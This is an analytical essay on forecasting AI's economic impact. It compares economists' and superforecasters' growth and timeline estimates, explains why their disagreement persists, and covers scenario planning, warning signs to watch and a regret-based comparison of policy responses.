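The growth forecasts are surprisingly low. The median economist expected that robots able to work in any factory in 2030 would raise growth twenty years later by only one percentage point. Economists mostly attributed this to slow diffusion, an ageing population, political trouble and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues suggest that people may have stayed too close to the historical growth rates shown on the screen. The ranges are more informative than the medians. The median economist saw a one-in-ten chance that, with rapid progress, growth would exceed 7 per cent in the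 late 2040s, which is faster than in the illustration.

Forecasts of capability differ far more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, superforecasters gave AI an 80 per cent chance of outperforming nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century. Their median date for this, assuming it happens, was 2047. They also expected AI to complete software tasks of about 3.5 hours with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. According to Todd, AI had already passed three hours in April.

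Five months later, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This milestone is, if anything, harder than the one superforecasters expected in 2047, so differing definitions can't explain the difference in dates. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers.

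They reached that date by extending several recent trends. The improvement in AI's research judgment gave the second half of 2027, the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do gave late 2027, and what staff said about their own productivity gave mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all these methods assume that a very recent acceleration will continue, and much of the data comes from one company.

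The forecast has also been unstable. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their dates had hardly changed and that they were somewhat more confident in them. At the time, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the speed-up that METR's evidence implied three months later. They were right to change their minds, but since their method was so wrong in August, their November forecast could also be wrong, in either direction.

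### Why agreement about AI does not produce agreement about growth

Karger and colleagues found that economists' disagreement about which AI scenario would happen accounted for only 0.3 per cent of the variance in their forecasts of growth in the late 2040s. Disagreement between economists about growth within the same scenario accounted for 19 per cent, and each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario accounted for 75 per cent. The study was testing the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve.

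This result arises partly because economists expect AI to have little effect on growth. Suppose two economists give rapid progress chances of 5 and 25 per cent, and both think it would add one percentage point to growth. Their growth forecasts would differ by only 0.2 points. If two AI engineers gave the same probabilities but thought rapid progress would raise growth from 2.5 to 20 per cent, their forecasts would differ by 3.5 points. So Cunningham could be right about engineers even if Karger and colleagues are right about economists. The rapid scenario also covers everything from a robot that can wash dishes anywhere to a superintelligence, so two people who chose it may have imagined very different machines.

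AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects published estimates of AI's yearly contribution to economic growth, which range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. By 2035, the difference comes to nearly a quadrillion dollars, more than the world produces in a decade at today's rate.

Debate has done little to narrow forecasters' disagreement about explosive economic growth. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2100. The median superforecaster began at 5 per cent and the median expert at 25 per cent. They read each other's arguments and could win rewards for predicting what the other side would say. By the end, the superforecasters' median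 had fallen to 2.5 per cent and the experts' had not changed. In a follow-up study, 22 people with opposing views spent 20 to 80 hours each learning to summarise the other side's case to its satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge.

The essay argues that the two sides disagree because the arguments are weak and because they start from different beliefs, formed over a lifetime from evidence that mostly has nothing to do with AI. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, can produce either ordinary or explosive growth, depending on the assumptions. An economist may have spent decades studying a growth rate that the computer and the internet barely changed, while an engineer may have watched AI pass one supposed limit after another.

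A simple calculation shows why weak evidence leaves such people in disagreement. Suppose that one person begins with a 5 per cent chance of explosive growth and another with 25 per cent, and both see evidence that is twice as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not. They should move to about 10 and 40 per cent, which are further apart than before. If the evidence were a hundred times as likely, they would move to 84 and 97 per cent and nearly agree. Observations that strongly favour one view could therefore settle the matter, though more debate is unlikely to.

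### Scenarios without probabilities

People who can't agree on probabilities can still prepare for several futures. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) sorts its scenarios by whether AI-automated research brings rapid progress or progress plateaus, and by whether one dominant actor develops advanced AI or several compete. It uses these distinctions to develop five scenarios, each with two endings.

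The scenarios are meant to test policies. For example, a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would help in the ending of CFG's plateau scenario where criminals misuse an open model, but would be a mistake in the ending where open models keep prices low for everyone. In another scenario, restrictions on open models help a few companies take control of the market. A government that considered only the criminals would miss these drawbacks. It might do better with a rule that delays publication until somebody has tested whether a model is dangerous.

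CFG's grid has a serious gap for anyone interested in a gradual singularity. It uses "gradual" to mean that AI progress plateaus and leaves narrower, specialised systems. AI that keeps improving while hospitals and building sites take decades to catch up fits neither column. Adding a third question, about how quickly AI spreads, would fix this but double the number of boxes.

Detailed scenarios can also seem more probable than they are. A scenario with ten independent events, each 80 per cent likely, has only an 11 per cent chance of coming true, even though every added event makes it easier to imagine. Scenarios are therefore a poor way to estimate what will happen, though they are good for finding weaknesses in a plan.

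### What to watch

An observation helps to distinguish a gradual path from a fast one only if it is much more likely on one of them. A new record on a mathematics test hardly helps, because people who expect either path expect such records. The table lists better signs.

| Observation | Gradual and world-wide | Fast and led by one project |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research done without people | Rises, but the last tasks take many years | Goes from half to nearly all within a year or two |
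| Pace of research results | A few times faster than before | Tens of times faster |
| The leader's margin | Stays at a few months | Grows with each new model |
| Capital's share of income | Climbs over decades | Changes little at first, then jumps |
| Doubling time of world output | Falls from 23 years to 12, then to 6 | Hardly moves until research has already taken off |

The first two signs need to be read together. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies might need more automation just to maintain the present pace of progress, as ideas get harder to find. If AI did 80 per cent of the research and results arrived no faster, that would be evidence for the gradual path. The leader's margin over its rivals is also useful, as far as we can judge it from released models.

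A gradual transition would take years to recognise from world output. Growth typically varies by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year, so it would take about nine years to distinguish an average of 4 per cent from one of 3 per cent with reasonable confidence. A fast transition would be obvious in output within a year, but that would be too late for a warning. Capital's share of income was already rising before generative AI, so only a faster rise would be much evidence of a transition.

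Sarma and colleagues rate the signals forecasters already use. They consider trends in computing power and investment robust, along with the general shift towards earlier dates, but give low ratings to specific dates and forecasts of economic impact. The ratings reflect how consistent the signals are and whether they come from independent sources, not how accurate they have been. Sarma and colleagues also suggest events that should make people reconsider a long timeline, such as AI independently completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research.

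They advise against tying an automatic response to every such threshold, because AI has already passed several that once seemed remarkable, including professional examinations, without much change in policy. The companies own the best data on AI research, and each has reasons to withhold them unless its competitors publish theirs. A legal duty to report would solve that problem, and governments could introduce one before they know which path they are on.

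### Choosing without knowing the odds

Planners call a situation deeply uncertain when people can't agree on the probabilities, or even on which model to use. One approach is to look for a policy that nobody would regret too much. The table gives invented costs, as percentages of a year's output, for three policies in three futures.

| Policy | AI plateaus | Gradual transition | Fast transition |
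|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and see | 0 | 4 | 30 |
| Hire inspectors, require reports, and prepare benefits and emergency powers | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Impose strict limits on AI now | 6 | 10 | 5 |

Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best policy for the future that actually happens. The largest possible regret is 25 points for waiting, 9 for strict limits and 7 for preparation. Preparation is therefore the safest choice by this test, though it is the best policy in only one of the three futures.

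The test ignores probabilities, and people with strong views about them will choose differently. If a plateau and a gradual transition are equally likely, preparation has the lowest expected loss until the chance of a fast transition passes 50 per cent. Above that, strict limits are better. In line with this, Lifland and colleagues expect a fast transition and want companies to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI. Someone who thinks their forecast for 2027 is wrong can reject that advice and still support having inspectors.

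Sarma and colleagues, who say that language models drafted most of their study under human direction and fact-checking, recommend different timing for different policies. Security measures should respond when a dangerous ability first appears in a laboratory, since a model that can help to design a pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Support for workers can wait until jobs and wages change, but governments need years to set up the system that pays it. They also acknowledge the danger of too much precaution, since almost any precaution can seem justified when compared with a catastrophe, and nobody can count the inventions that a bad rule prevented. If the shortest timelines are right, much of the preparation would come too late.

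Retraining is a popular policy that depends on an unstated forecast about automation. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 72 per cent of economists supported paying for displaced workers to retrain, while only 14 per cent supported guaranteed government jobs, which 57 per cent of the public wanted. Retraining makes sense if an accountant can spend two years becoming an electrician and then work for twenty, but much less if robots can rewire houses by then. Several of the economists worried that automation might move faster than people could retrain.

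Some policies can adjust automatically as AI develops. A government could set up a fund, backed by assets or a tax on capital, that pays every citizen more as labour's share of income falls. That share is now about 55 per cent by the survey's measure, and the median economist expects it to be 50 per cent in 2050, or 45 per cent if AI progress is rapid. The fund would pay out little in a plateau and a great deal after a fast transition, without anyone having to predict which was coming. The pension fund could similarly promise the student a share of whatever its investments earn, with a guaranteed minimum low enough to afford if growth never speeds up.
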